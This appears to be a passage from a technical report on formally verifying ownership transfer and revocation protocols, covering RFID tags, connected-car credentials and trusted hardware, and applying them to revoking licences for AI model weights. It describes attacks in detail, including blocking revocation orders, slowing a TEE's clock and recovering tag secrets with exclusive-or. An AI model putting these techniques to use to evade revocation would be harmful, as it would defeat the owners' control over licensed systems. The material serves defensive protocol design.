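   =|> State' := 9 /\ Tempid' := new()
       /\ Cred' := Tempid' /\ SND({Tempid'}_Nb)

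% server: allow someone to use the device
4. State = 9 /\ RCV({use.Cred.M'}_Kcks)
   =|> State' := 11 /\ request(C,UB,use_m,M')

% new owner: receive the credential, then use the device
2. State = 8 /\ RCV({Tempid'}_Nb)
   =|> State' := 10 /\ M' := new()
       /\ SND({use.Tempid'.M'}_Kcks)
       /\ witness(UB,C,use_m,M')

% environment
session(a,b,c,ks,ida,idc,pwa)
/\ session(i,b,c,ks,idi,idc,pwi)

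% goal
authentication_on use_m
```

The sessions now pass user names and passwords to the roles, and the intruder initially knows `idi`, `idc`, `pwi` and the constant `use`. In the second session, the intruder sells its own device to the honest buyer c.

The goal is that the server allows use of the device after the transfer only if the new owner asked for it. A dishonest old owner can violate this in two ways. If the server doesn't replace the old credential, which corresponds to leaving out `Cred' := Tempid'`, the old password still works. Otherwise, the old owner can try to obtain the new credential.

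Working through this version by hand shows that it can be attacked. The intruder sends message 3 in the new owner's name, with its own nonce, and completes the other steps as the seller. It receives the temporary identity and uses it to send a use request. The server issues `request(b,c,use_m,m)`, but c never issued a matching witness event. If the server encrypted the temporary identity with a public key that the new owner had registered in advance, the old owner could not read it, regardless of who sent message 3.

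The HLPSL model also leaves out attacks by software that the old owner installed on the device. Pradeep and Singh criticise Jürgen Bohn's earlier scheme for lending devices because the owner could install software that records data before encryption and after decryption. The same objection applies to a sale, since the new owner enters everything on a device that the old owner set up. The model cannot represent this attack because it treats the new owner and the device as one honest role.

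### The companion study

Bhat, Pradeep and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Verification of Safety Properties for Ownership Authentication Transfer Protocol*, examined the same protocol by other methods, first describing it in Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation for programs that run side by side and exchange messages. Their process for the old owner includes a claim that N_B, the nonce that protects message 6, is secret, which suggests that the old owner does have it.

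They then check a model with NuSMV, a program that explores every state of a finite system. NuSMV has no built-in Dolev-Yao intruder, so the modeller has to specify by hand what an intruder can do. Bhat and colleagues do not print the model itself, but they give two properties in a logic called CTL. In this logic, AG p means that p is true in every reachable state. Slightly simplified, the properties are:

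- AG(old owner claims secrecy) → AG(new owner has the message)
- AG(old owner is running) → AG(new owner has finished)

The authentication property means that if the old owner is running the protocol in every reachable state, the new owner has finished in every reachable state. If the model includes a state before the protocol starts, the old owner is not running there, so the condition is false and the property is trivially true. Agreement needs the opposite order: the new owner may finish only if the old owner was running earlier. One way to write this in CTL is

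¬E[¬running U (finished ∧ ¬running)],

which means that no path reaches "finished" without passing through "running". The secrecy property has a similar problem, and it doesn't mention the intruder at all.

Bhat and colleagues report results for five properties. Three were true, one about the old owner's claim of secrecy and two about the owners taking part in the protocol with each other. The other two are about an intruder that sends one of the owners' credentials to the server. NuSMV found both false and produced counterexamples, which the researchers take as evidence that the intruder cannot get in.

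That conclusion does not follow. Leaving out some conditions, the printed output for one of these properties has the form

AG(intruder sends B's user name and nonce → AG(intruder has the transfer confirmation)).

If this property is false, then in at least one trace the intruder sends the credentials and does not always have the confirmation. The intruder could still get the confirmation in other traces. To rule that out, NuSMV would have to prove AG ¬(intruder has the transfer confirmation).

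The study concludes that the protocol is safe to use, but none of the five properties covers what the previous owner can do after the sale. It therefore does not fill the gap in the AVISPA analysis.

### A server that refuses service

An ordinary seller may well lose access under this protocol, because the server deletes the seller's old password and rejects it from then on, and the device is of little use without the server. Neither study checked this explanation. A thief who finds the device switched off and has no password would also get little use from it.

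This is the main difference from an earlier design by Tam and Newmarch, in which the old owner reports the sale to the device, which then prompts the new owner to accept it. Pradeep and Singh object that a first-time buyer has no other device on which to receive the prompt, and they have the central server record who owns the device.

An analyst could prove part of this with a better specification, such as one with the variable `Cred`. But whether the device is useless without the server depends on its hardware and software, so no exchange of messages can settle it. If a laptop still starts and opens its files offline, a thief can use it without contacting the server. Pradeep and Singh note that people keep valuable information on their devices as well as on the server. The claim that nobody but the owner can use the device therefore holds only for functions that need the server's approval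 each time. It does not hold for running model weights from an ordinary file, which needs no server.

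## How is "the previous owner can no longer use it" stated formally?

Pradeep and Singh's AVISPA specification had no goal about what the seller can do after the sale. Van Deursen and colleagues had already published definitions in 2009 that could supply one. They wrote the definitions for RFID tags but expected them to apply wherever ownership has a similar meaning. The property closest to "the previous owner can no longer use it" is exclusive ownership, which is defined using two simpler notions, owner and holder.

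### Owners and holders

Van Deursen and colleagues define ownership of a tag by a test protocol P, an exchange that an owner must be able to complete. In many systems, the protocol by which a tag and a reader authenticate each other is a suitable test. They don't define the owner as whoever knows the tag's secret key, because that doesn't fit systems in which a trusted server has to approve each use.

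Nobody runs the test on the real tag. To find out whether R owns tag T in state s, the analyst starts from a copy of s and lets R and T run P once, along with any third party the test needs. The intruder takes no part, and every message arrives. If at least one such run succeeds, R is an owner:

owns(R, T, s) ⇔ R and T can complete P from state s when nobody interferes.

A badly chosen test misses problems. Suppose the test is whether the previous owner can authenticate with a key, but the product's tag also gives its serial number to any reader. A previous owner without the key fails the test but can still read the number and track the product.

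No participant can see the state of the whole system, so a company may be wrong about which tags it owns. Each participant therefore keeps a variable for each tag, which is true if the participant believes it owns the tag. A participant whose variable is true is a holder:

holds(R, T, s) ⇔ R's variable for T is true in state s.

Setting the variable to false is a release, and setting it to true is an obtain. A seller normally releases the tag at the start of a transfer, and the buyer obtains it at the end, after confirming that the tag has changed. Holding and owning cannot change at the same moment, because ownership changes when the tag updates its memory, and other parties can only learn of the update later.

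### Four security properties

A set of protocols provides secure ownership if every holder is an owner. In every state s of every trace, for every participant R and tag T:

holds(R, T, s) ⇒ owns(R, T, s).

Exclusive ownership means that if someone holds a tag, nobody else owns it:

holds(R, T, s) ⇒ ¬∃R′ ≠ R: owns(R′, T, s).

*Security of RFID protocols* (van Deursen, 2011) points out that secure ownership and exclusive ownership do not imply each other. If A and B both know the key and B is the holder, B's ownership is secure but not exclusive. If an attacker has scrambled the key so that nobody can use the tag, B's ownership is exclusive but not secure.

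When A sells a tag to B, exclusive ownership means that A fails the test once B has obtained the tag. A can keep all the old keys as long as they no longer work. But the property does not restrict A after A releases the tag and before B obtains it, when neither is a holder. If an intruder blocks the last message of the transfer, this interval may never end, and A can keep using the tag without violating exclusive ownership.

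In van Deursen's 2011 version, the ownership test starts by emptying the intruder's knowledge. Read literally, this means a dishonest A can fail the test even if it knows the current key. In the proofs, van Deursen counts the intruder as an owner whenever it knows the tag's secret, and an analyst using the definition should do the same.

A protocol Q is an ownership transfer protocol if it can turn a non-owner into an owner. That is, in at least one state, some R cannot complete P but can complete Q followed by P. Secure ownership transfer then requires every new owner to have become one because somebody released the tag. Suppose R does not own T in state sₖ but does in sₖ₊₁. Then:

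- an earlier event must have released T to R, or to a participant E that the intruder controls;
- it must be the most recent release of T;
- it must not also account for another change of ownership.

The exception for E is there because the intruder can pass on a tag without issuing a release.

The last property, desynchronisation resistance, concerns tags that stop working for everybody. A tag and its reader often update a shared secret at the end of a run. If an attacker makes them compute different values, they may never be able to communicate again. A protocol resists this if a tag that has an owner in one state also has one in the next:

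∃R: owns(R, T, sᵢ) ⇒ ∃R′: owns(R′, T, sᵢ₊₁).

This version still holds if an attacker locks out every honest owner but keeps its own access. Van Deursen fixed this flaw in 2011 by counting only honest owners.

Van Deursen and colleagues prove that exclusive ownership and desynchronisation resistance together imply secure ownership if every holder in the initial state is an owner and participants become holders only when they own the tag.

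The proof is by contradiction. Suppose R holds T in state sᵢ but does not own it.

1. By exclusive ownership, nobody else owns T in sᵢ either, so T has no owner.
2. By desynchronisation resistance, a tag with no owner in sᵢ had none in sᵢ₋₁. Repeating this step back to s₀ shows that T never had an owner.
3. R therefore never owned T, so it cannot have become a holder along the way. It must have been a holder from the start.
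4. This contradicts the condition on the initial state.

Put less formally, if the tag always works for somebody and nobody but the holder can use it, it must work for the holder.

### A seller who keeps access

Yoon and Yoo's 2008 ownership transfer protocol satisfies none of the three ownership properties. The tag and its owner share a pseudonym p, the tag's identity encrypted with a key. Anyone who knows p can communicate with the tag, so van Deursen and colleagues test for ownership by checking whether a party can prove it knows p.

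The protocol uses exclusive-or, written ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. It follows that x ⊕ 0 = x and x ⊕ x = 0. An owner changes the pseudonym from p to p′ as follows:

1. The reader sends a nonce n.
2. The tag replies with h(p ⊕ n), which the reader uses to identify it.
3. The reader sends a = h(p) ⊕ p′ and b = h(p ⊕ p′).
4. The tag computes h(p) ⊕ a, which equals p′. It checks b and replaces p with p′.

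In a sale, the seller changes the pseudonym from p₀ to p₁ and gives p₁ to the buyer over a secure channel. The buyer then changes it from p₁ to p₂.

An outsider can take over the tag by choosing a convenient nonce. Before the sale, it sends n = 0, and the tag replies with h(p₀ ⊕ 0) = h(p₀). During the first phase, the outsider records a₁ = h(p₀) ⊕ p₁. It then computes

a₁ ⊕ h(p₀) = p₁.

The outsider is now an owner, although the seller released the tag to someone else, so secure ownership transfer fails. If the outsider also listens to the third phase, it can find p₂ the same way, run the update itself, and choose a pseudonym that the buyer doesn't know. The buyer is then still the holder but can no longer use the tag, which violates secure ownership.

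A dishonest seller has an even easier task because it already knows p₁. In the third phase, the buyer sends a₂ = h(p₁) ⊕ p₂. The seller computes h(p₁), overhears a₂ and combines them:

a₂ ⊕ h(p₁) = p₂.

For example, if h(p₁) is 0110 and p₂ is 0011, the buyer sends 0101. The seller recovers the new pseudonym by computing 0101 ⊕ 0110 = 0011. A tag that rejected the nonce 0 would stop the outsider's query but not the seller, who never has to query the tag.

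Of the properties above, only exclusive ownership rules out a seller who remains an owner just by listening. Ownership is still secure in this case because the buyer can use the tag. Secure ownership transfer doesn't exclude the seller either, because it applies only when someone becomes an owner, and the seller was one already.

Van Deursen's 2011 thesis describes an attack that doesn't need a sale. An outsider sends 0, receives h(p), and sends it back as both a and b. The tag computes h(p) ⊕ h(p) = 0 as its new pseudonym. The check succeeds because h(p ⊕ 0) = h(p), and from then on anyone can use the tag with the pseudonym 0.

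### A tag that nobody can use

Song and Mitchell designed their 2008 authentication protocol to survive blocked messages. The reader keeps the previous secrets as a backup in case the tag misses an update. Van Deursen and colleagues defeat this backup with an attack that uses exclusive-or and bit rotation.

The tag stores k, and the reader stores both k and a value s with k = h(s). In a normal run, the tag picks a nonce m and sends k ⊕ m. The reader recovers m and replies with c = s ⊕ rot(m), where rot shifts the bits by half the length of the string. The attacker blocks c and then queries the tag itself. The tag picks a new nonce m′ and sends k ⊕ m′. Combining the tag's two messages cancels k and leaves m ⊕ m′, so the attacker can compute

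c ⊕ rot(m ⊕ m′) = s ⊕ rot(m′).

The tag accepts this reply and calculates a new key from s, k, m′ and the attacker's nonce. Nobody can use the tag any more, because the attacker doesn't know s or k, the reader doesn't have the two new nonces, and the backup contains only the key that the tag has just replaced.

The transfer protocol in *RFID Tag Ownership Transfer* (Song, 2008) builds on this exchange and has the same weakness. *Vulnerability Analysis of RFID Protocols for Tag Ownership Transfer* (2010) reports weaknesses in both protocols relating to most of their intended security properties.

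### Tracing the past and the future

Early work on RFID transfers was mostly about privacy. According to van Deursen and colleagues, the first treatment was *A Scalable, Delegatable Pseudonym Protocol Enabling Ownership Transfer of RFID Tags*, by Molnar, Soppera and Wagner. In its protocol, a trusted centre stops identifying the tag for the old owner and starts identifying it for the new one.

Song lists two privacy goals. Old owner privacy means that the new owner cannot trace the tag's past interactions, and new owner privacy means that the old owner can no longer identify or trace the tag. These goals are also called backward and forward privacy, but which name refers to which goal varies between papers. Exclusive ownership is necessary for new owner privacy if owners can trace their tags, but it isn't sufficient, because a previous owner may recognise a tag that it can no longer use.

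The old owner can protect the privacy of its past interactions with the tag by changing the tag's secret just before the sale. In Song's protocol, the new secret comes from a one-way hash, so the buyer cannot use it to compute earlier secrets.

Protecting the buyer is harder, since the seller knows the secret at the moment of sale. Song's remedy is a further update after the transfer. The tag stores t, and the buyer has t and a value s with t = h(s). To install a new secret t′, the buyer sends a nonce r together with

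M₁ = fₜ(r) ⊕ t′ and M₂ = s ⊕ rot(t′),

where fₜ is a hash that uses t as its key. The tag computes t′ = M₁ ⊕ fₜ(r), uses t′ to recover s from M₂, and accepts the update if h(s) = t. A seller who hears the exchange can find t′ by the same calculation, because it also knows t. Song therefore specifies that the buyer should perform the update at a distance from the seller's readers.

Sohizadeh Abyaneh (2012), in *On the Privacy of Two Tag Ownership Transfer Protocols for RFIDs*, notes that most schemes without a trusted third party assume that the owners share a secure channel and that the new owner can update the tag in an isolated environment. Public-key encryption could make isolation unnecessary, since the tag could send a new secret that only the new owner can decrypt, but Song considered it too demanding for the tags of the time. The Dolev-Yao intruder hears every message, so a proof that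 relies on isolation needs a weaker intruder for at least one exchange. Elkhiyaoui, Blass and Molva, in *ROTIV*, explicitly assume that the adversary misses at least one communication between the tag and its owner, and argue that continuous listening is unrealistic in a supply chain.

Isolation helps only if the update adds something the old owner cannot predict. In a protocol by Chen and colleagues that Sohizadeh Abyaneh analyses, the tag has two keys and updates one of them by applying a fixed function to its previous value. A past owner can therefore calculate all later values of that key, including those from sessions it did not overhear. With this key, the tag's fixed identity and one overheard session, the past owner can also find the other key and then impersonate the tag.

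Sohizadeh Abyaneh also claims that past owners can trace ROTIV tags, but the published test does not support this. In simplified form, the test checks whether v = ψ · (v/ψ), where v comes from an overheard message and ψ is a fixed value for the tag. This equation is true for every v, so the test cannot distinguish one tag from another.

### Stating the property for a tool

Van Deursen and colleagues found their attacks by hand, although they designed the model so that a model checker could verify the properties. Later researchers have used automated tools to check similar properties.

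Gunnarsson and Gehrmann, in *Secure Ownership Transfer for the Internet of Things*, present a protocol for transferring a whole group of connected devices with the help of a trusted server. One of their requirements, "No Double Ownership", is that the old and new owners never control a device at the same time, even during the transfer, which makes it stricter than exclusive ownership. They argue informally that the protocol meets this requirement. Their Tamarin model leaves out the steps in which a device contacts the new owner, destroys the old key and receives its permanent new one.

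The model does include a property about a dishonest old owner, whose keys the intruder receives. Slightly simplified, with Reveal(X) meaning that the intruder has received X's keys, the printed version is:

(device and new owner share K) ∧ Reveal(A) ∧ ¬∃B: Reveal(B) ⇒ the intruder never learns K.

A is meant to be the old owner and B the new one, but nothing in the formula prevents B from being A. The conditions therefore require both that somebody's keys have leaked and that nobody's have. No trace can satisfy both, so the property is true of every protocol, even an insecure one. The matching property about a dishonest new owner has the same fault, so Tamarin's proofs of the two printed properties provide no evidence about dishonest owners, though the file that Gunnarsson and Gehrmann ran may differ. An analyst could repair the first property by adding the new owner's name to the event that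 records K and excluding only traces in which that owner's keys leak.

Bussa, Sisto and Valenza (2023), in *Formal Verification of the FDO Protocol*, found a case in which a previous owner keeps access. They used ProVerif to analyse FIDO Device Onboard (FDO), a standard for connecting new devices to their owner's systems. A voucher containing a chain of entries proves ownership. At each sale, the seller adds a signed entry that names the buyer's public key.

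ProVerif proved the expected secrecy and authentication properties when everyone in the supply chain was honest. It found an attack when the intruder was a middleman who buys a device and resells it. The middleman keeps a copy of the voucher that was valid before the resale, which lacks the last entry. The device was switched off while it changed hands, so it cannot detect that an entry is missing. It accepts the shorter voucher, and the middleman gains full control.

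### What the tag contributes

When a protocol does provide exclusive ownership, much of the work is done by the tag. Every such proof in this model relies on four things that an ordinary file of weights does not provide:

- There is one tag. T is a single participant with a single memory, so an update to that memory affects everyone who tries to use the tag.
- The tag holds the current secret. Whether A passes the test depends on what is in the tag's memory now, even if A remembers every earlier value.
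- The tag overwrites the old secret. The FIDO device has no record of the latest sale to replace the earlier one, so an old voucher still works.
- Nobody can use the tag without its taking part. The test protocol has a role for T, so a previous owner cannot complete it with stored keys alone.

All four depend on the tag being an honest role whose memory nobody can read or copy. In the 2009 model, the intruder can act only on messages and cannot open a tag. Tamper resistance is therefore an assumption of the model, and many real tags lack it. Song writes that the memory of low-cost tags is typically not tamper-resistant, and that attackers may extract its contents through side channels (physical signals such as power consumption). Van Deursen's thesis also covers systems whose keys an attacker can recover, and analyses memory dumps from an RFID system in use in Luxembourg.

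An attacker who reads the current secret can often pass the ownership test, and may be able to copy it to a second device that behaves like the original. Song's design offers some protection because the tag stores only t, while an owner must also know s. But a thief who has t and intercepts the owner's next update can calculate t′ and then s, just as the tag would. If the thief also blocks that update, the tag still has t and will accept an update from the thief.

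Some analyses allow for physical attacks. In Sohizadeh Abyaneh's model, the adversary can issue a "Corrupt" query and receive everything stored on a tag. Gunnarsson and Gehrmann assume that an attacker, possibly the old owner, can break into a limited number of devices, since the effort grows with each one. They require that breaking into one device must not let the attacker impersonate any other.

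## What can be proved when a trusted component carries out the revocation?

The proofs about RFID tags depend on the tag following its program and keeping its memory private. Researchers who study connected cars make the same assumption about a piece of hardware in each car, and they have used Tamarin to verify revocation itself. In vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, cars broadcast signed messages about their position, their speed and hazards on the road. A faulty or malicious car can cause accidents by sending false messages, so an authority needs a way to shut it out.

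Privacy makes this harder, because anyone with enough receivers could follow a car that signed everything with one key. Each car therefore switches regularly between pseudonyms, which are short-lived certificates that don't name the car. When other cars report false messages, they can give the authority only the pseudonym that signed them, but the authority has to disable all of the sender's pseudonyms.

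One solution is a trusted component, such as a protected chip or a TEE, that stores the car's private keys and signs its messages. The rest of the car never handles the keys, so the car can no longer take part once the component erases them. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (Papadimitratos, Buttyan and colleagues, 2008) describes an early design in which the authority sends a signed "kill" command and the component deletes everything in its memory. The component acknowledges the command before it erases its long-term signing key, so the acknowledgement shows only that the command arrived. *REWIRE* (Förster, Löhr and colleagues) proposes a version in which the authority never learns which car it is revoking. The authority broadcasts an order that names the reported pseudonym, and the component that owns this pseudonym disables all of the car's pseudonyms.

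### Three protocols and seven goals

Whitefield, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols*, used Tamarin to analyse two versions of REWIRE, called Plain and R-token, and a repaired protocol of their own, O-token. In Plain, the authority's order and the car's confirmation are

sign((revoke, p, reason), sR) and sign((confirm, p), sp),

where p is the pseudonym, and sR and sp are the private keys of the authority and the pseudonym. The researchers checked up to seven goals for each protocol.

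| Goal | Plain | R-token | O-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: an honest run can finish | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G2: when the authority finishes a run, a car really took part (weak agreement) | Yes | No | Yes |
| G3: the two also agree on their roles and the data (non-injective agreement) | Yes | No | Yes |
| G4: the messages also came in the intended order (non-injective synchronisation) | Yes | No | Yes |
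| G5: a car can still confirm after changing its pseudonym | No | Yes | Yes |
| G6: a car that receives the order revokes itself and creates a confirmation | Not applicable | Yes | Yes |
| G7: if the authority accepts a confirmation, the car has processed the order | Not applicable | No | Yes |

Plain fails if a car has already switched from pseudonym p₁ to p₂ and deleted p₁ when the authority orders the revocation of p₁. The component doesn't recognise p₁ as its own and ignores the order, so the car can go on sending false messages as p₂. Förster and colleagues had already designed R-token to fix this flaw.

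R-token adds an encrypted token to each pseudonym, which only the car's own component can decrypt. Every component tries to decrypt the token in each order, and the right one succeeds whichever pseudonym it is using at the time. The component then signs a confirmation with the car's long-term key. The authority doesn't have the matching public key, so it can't check the signature. Tamarin found that an intruder can exploit this:

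1. The authority broadcasts an order that contains the token τ.
2. The intruder blocks the order and copies τ.
3. The intruder makes up a signing key s and sends sign((confirm, τ), s).
4. The authority accepts the confirmation, and the car carries on as before.

This flaw was new, and R-token's designers have accepted it. R-token satisfies G5, but Whitefield and colleagues explain that it does so because any car can create a confirmation.

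The repaired protocol, O-token, satisfies all seven goals. It adds an extra key pair for each pseudonym. The pseudonym contains the new public key and the new private key, which is encrypted under a long-term key that the component holds. When the order arrives, the component decrypts the private key and signs the confirmation with it. The authority can check this signature using the public key in the pseudonym, without learning which car replied.

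The confirmation contains no nonce, and none of the goals is injective agreement. This does little harm in a car, because each pseudonym has its own key and an old confirmation is still true. But if a builder renewed a revoked licence under the same key and later revoked it again, an attacker could replay an old "stopped, licence 7" message.

### What the proofs assume

Whitefield and colleagues state two assumptions about the trusted component: "vehicle keys cannot be leaked" and "vehicles cannot ignore revocation messages". The intruder controls the network and the rest of the car, but not the component or the authorities.

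If keys could leak, a thief could copy them before the order arrived and keep that copy after the component erased its own. The thief could also sign a false confirmation. The assumption about ignoring messages matters even more to the proof, because it builds the component's compliance into the model. G6 is therefore close to a restatement of that assumption. G7 is a more substantial result, because it connects what the authority believes to what has happened inside the car, and R-token shows that a protocol can fail G7 even when every component complies. Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that people still disagree about whether this is the right trust model for cars.

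Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis (2018), in *Remote Credential Management with Mutual Attestation for Trusted Execution Environments*, make a similar assumption about TEEs in general. In their protocol, a manager checks the TEE's software by attestation, sends it a list of revoked credentials to delete, and receives an acknowledgement. They found no attacks when they analysed the protocol with Scyther, another symbolic analysis tool. But they warn that a malicious device may keep revoked credentials and try to reuse them. They propose reporting such use to the authority that decommissions compromised devices. This can work for a credential because its holder has to present it to somebody.

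### Why the intruder can always block the order

Even a component that cannot ignore a revocation order must receive the order before it can act, and a Dolev-Yao intruder controls which messages arrive. Suppose the intruder blocks the order revoking one car, while another car remains in good standing. The components in the two cars have received the same messages, so they are in the same state and behave the same way. The component in the car in good standing has to sign messages, so the one in the revoked car signs them too.

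The authority can repeat the order, but the intruder can block every copy. The authority can infer little from a missing confirmation, because the car may be switched off, or it may have obeyed and the intruder blocked its reply. A protocol that relies on orders alone therefore cannot guarantee prompt revocation.

All seven goals hold for O-token even though its model includes traces in which the intruder blocks every revocation order. This is possible because G1 and G5 require only that some run succeeds, and the other goals apply only after a message has arrived. Whitefield and colleagues leave for future work the property that every revocation request is eventually confirmed. That property would fail against this intruder unless the model also required the network to deliver some messages.

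If an adversary controls the link to the car, Papadimitratos and colleagues fall back on revocation lists, which identify the certificates other cars should reject. Another option is to let certificates expire and refuse to issue new ones. Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems*, calculate that a car with a week's supply of certificates can keep using them for up to seven days after the authority revokes it. A car with a three-year supply would not have to request more for three years.

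### Heartbeats that carry the order

Expiry works against an intruder who blocks messages because the car needs something new from the authority to continue, so blocking messages only hastens expiry. A heartbeat, a short signed message that the authority sends at regular intervals, applies the same principle on a scale of seconds. Förster and colleagues suggested that a component should delete its keys if it received nothing for a long time. But if revocation orders and heartbeats are separate messages, an intruder can block the orders and let the heartbeats through. Whitefield and colleagues therefore suggested putting the orders inside the heartbeats.

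*Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a full protocol and verifies it in Tamarin. Each heartbeat contains the current time and a list of pseudonyms to revoke, both covered by a single signature, so the intruder can't remove a pseudonym from the list without invalidating the signature.

The protocol doesn't need a trusted clock in the car. The component's time moves forward only when it processes a heartbeat, and it puts this time on every message it signs. Other cars reject a message if its timestamp is more than T behind their own time, where T is a tolerance that the authority chooses. Suppose the authority revokes a car at time t:

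1. The attacker blocks every later heartbeat, so the component's time never passes t.
2. Every message that the component signs is therefore dated t or earlier.
3. An honest car rejects these messages once its own time passes t + T.
4. An honest car's time may itself be up to T behind the authority's, so the last acceptance comes no later than t + 2T.

With a tolerance of 30 seconds, the limit is one minute. Tamarin proved the result up to step 3, for any value of T. Step 4 is a hand calculation that assumes honest cars receive heartbeats often enough to keep up.

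Tamarin has no built-in way to model the passage of time, so the researchers used a counter that goes up by one. The main proof took 1,964 steps, and they had to write a script to set which parts Tamarin solved first. In their model, a component also revokes itself if it receives a message dated more than T ahead of its own time. This lets the authority remove a name from the list after T, which keeps the list short.

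Scopelliti and colleagues also simulated 400 cars, a tenth of them malicious, on a network that dropped or delayed 80% of heartbeats. The attackers blocked any heartbeat that named one of their pseudonyms. The median time to effective revocation was 32 seconds, and 99% of revocations took effect within 40 seconds. Encrypting the heartbeats made evasion harder because the attackers had to guess which ones to block. A shorter tolerance speeds up revocation but also cuts off more honest cars with poor reception.

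### From heartbeats to leases

In this design, other cars enforce the time limit. A revoked component that receives no more heartbeats can keep signing messages forever, but nobody accepts them. A company that runs a model wants the answers for itself and has no reason to reject them. The runtime, which decrypts the weights and uses them to answer queries, therefore has to stop by itself, which requires a clock.

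Scopelliti and colleagues also verified a version with a trusted clock, in which the component revokes itself when its clock is more than T past the time in its latest heartbeat. They used Tamarin to prove that the component performs no operations at all after t + T. They also proved the 2T limit on accepted messages without the hand calculation. The model assumes that the component and the authority have perfectly synchronised clocks, so any real difference between the clocks has to be added to the limits.

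This is in effect a lease, a permission that lapses unless someone renews it. The Weight Custody Manifest uses leases for model weights. Suppose the builder gives company A's runtime a signed lease that expires 24 hours after issue. The runtime allows a one-hour grace period in case the network fails, and its clock may be wrong by up to five minutes. In the worst case, the runtime's clock is five minutes slow, the builder revokes the licence a moment after renewing the lease, and A blocks every message from then on.

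| Builder's clock | Runtime's clock | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 5 minutes earlier | The builder renews the lease and then revokes the licence |
| 24:00 | 23:55 | The lease expires, but the runtime doesn't know it yet |
| 24:05 | 24:00 | The grace period starts |
| 25:05 | 25:00 | The runtime stops |

The longest possible use after revocation is therefore

24 hours + 1 hour + 5 minutes = 25 hours and 5 minutes.

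If A doesn't block the order, its runtime can stop at once. The clock assumption is that, until the runtime stops, its clock is never more than five minutes behind the builder's, even if A tries to slow it down, pause it or set it back. A fast clock only makes the runtime stop earlier. An attacker gets the same grace period as an honest customer, because the runtime can't distinguish a broken network from a blocked one.

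The limit also depends on how the lease is written. If it ran for 24 hours from the moment the runtime received it, A could store a signed lease for a month before delivering it. The limit also rises to 31 hours and 5 minutes if the builder renews six hours before the old lease expires and adds 24 hours to the old expiry time, because the new lease then lasts 30 hours.

### The trusted clock

Five minutes is more than enough if nobody tampers with the machine's clock. The Network Time Protocol, the usual way to synchronise computers, allows a clock to drift by about 1.3 seconds a day. But a TEE often depends on the machine's operator for the time, and in the licensing case the operator is the customer.

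*An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) shows how an operator can slow the clock of a TEE based on Intel SGX, which isolates a single program. The Triad protocol lets such TEEs get the time from a remote server and from each other. A TEE measures time with the processor's tick counter, so it must first determine the number of ticks per second. It sends the server a request to reply after a set wait, and counts the ticks until the reply arrives. In the paper's implementation, the waits are zero and one second, and the difference between the two counts gives the number of ticks per second.

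The requests are encrypted, but the operator can infer the length of each wait from the timing of the replies. If the operator delays only the one-second replies by another second, the TEE counts twice as many ticks as it should, and its clock runs at half speed. Without a later correction, the 25 hours on the runtime's clock would take 50 hours.

*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) presents a more resistant protocol, in which TEEs compare their clocks with the server's and with each other's. The protocol assumes that attackers control the operating systems of fewer than half the machines in the group. This assumption may be reasonable in a shared data centre, but it fails if company A administers every machine.

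Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, which isolate a whole virtual machine, offer a better basis for leases because they protect the counter even from a malicious operator. The counter measures elapsed time but doesn't give the date, so the runtime can send a new nonce with each renewal request and count the 24 hours from that request. The builder includes the nonce in the signed lease, so A can't substitute an old lease, and the counter only has to measure the lease's length correctly.

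A builder can also limit the number of queries. With a lease, the number of unauthorised operations can be as high as their rate multiplied by the length of the lease, according to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a paper on revoking permissions from AI agents. At ten queries a second, 25 hours and 5 minutes allows 903,000 queries. If each permission instead covers only n operations before the agent has to check in again, n is the limit at any speed. This budget needs no clock, but it does need a counter that A can't reset. The limit applies to each permission separately, so a customer with five permissions could make up to 5n queries after the builder revokes them all.

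## What can be proved about a protocol that revokes a licence to weights?

The small protocol below combines the parts described so far (a trusted component, a signed order and a confirmation) into a procedure for revoking a licence to weights. It is an invented example, much simpler than a real product. All the proofs were done by hand, and no tool has checked them.

The builder encrypts the weights W with a key k and lets anyone copy the encrypted file. It gives k to a key broker, a service that releases the key to approved runtimes. The runtime works inside a TEE on company A's machine. The TEE's hardware signs reports that contain a measurement, a cryptographic hash that identifies the software loaded into the TEE. The protocol has five messages:

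1. The broker sends the runtime a new nonce n.
2. The runtime returns a signed report with its measurement, n and a new public key E.
3. The broker sends k and a signed lease, both encrypted so that only the holder of E's private key can read them.
4. Later, the broker sends a signed order to stop, with another new nonce r.
5. The runtime deletes k and W and returns a signed report that contains r.

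Existing designs work in similar ways. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes the first three messages as part of the Weight Custody Manifest. *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models* (Cai, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a counterpart to the last two. In its system, a TEE holds a small add-on to a model. When the owner sends a signed revocation request, the TEE erases the add-on and returns a final signed report with a revocation marker. The paper's security analysis is a prose comparison with other techniques and contains no symbolic proof.

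### The protocol as rewriting rules

In Tamarin's notation, a rule lists the facts it requires on the left, the events it records in the middle of the arrow, and the facts it adds on the right. Applying the rule uses up the facts on the left, except those marked as persistent with an exclamation mark. Three facts have a special meaning: `Fr(n)` creates a new random value n, `Out(m)` gives the message m to the intruder, and `In(m)` accepts any message m that the intruder can construct.

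According to Tamarin Prover's *Model Specification using Rules*, analysts usually represent a participant's memory and its position in the protocol with a single "state fact". Here, `Running(a, e, k, W)` means the runtime on machine a has loaded the weights and still has k, W and its private key e.

In the rules, `<x, y, ...>` denotes a pair or longer list. The term `pk(e)` is the public key for the private key e, and `seal(x, E)` is x encrypted with the public key E. The model's answer to the query x is `infer(W, x)`. The intruder can compute this answer if it has both W and x, because running the model takes only ordinary software.

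The first rules set up the builder, the machines and the licences:

```
rule Setup:                        // fires only once
  [ Fr(W), Fr(k), Fr(b) ]
  --[ Made(W, k) ]->
  [ !ModelKey(k), !BrokerKey(b), Out(enc(W, k)), Out(pk(b)) ]

rule Machine:
  [ Fr(a) ] --> [ !Hardware(a), Idle(a), Out(pk(a)) ]

rule Grant:
  [ Fr(l), !Hardware(a) ] --> [ Active(l, a) ]
```

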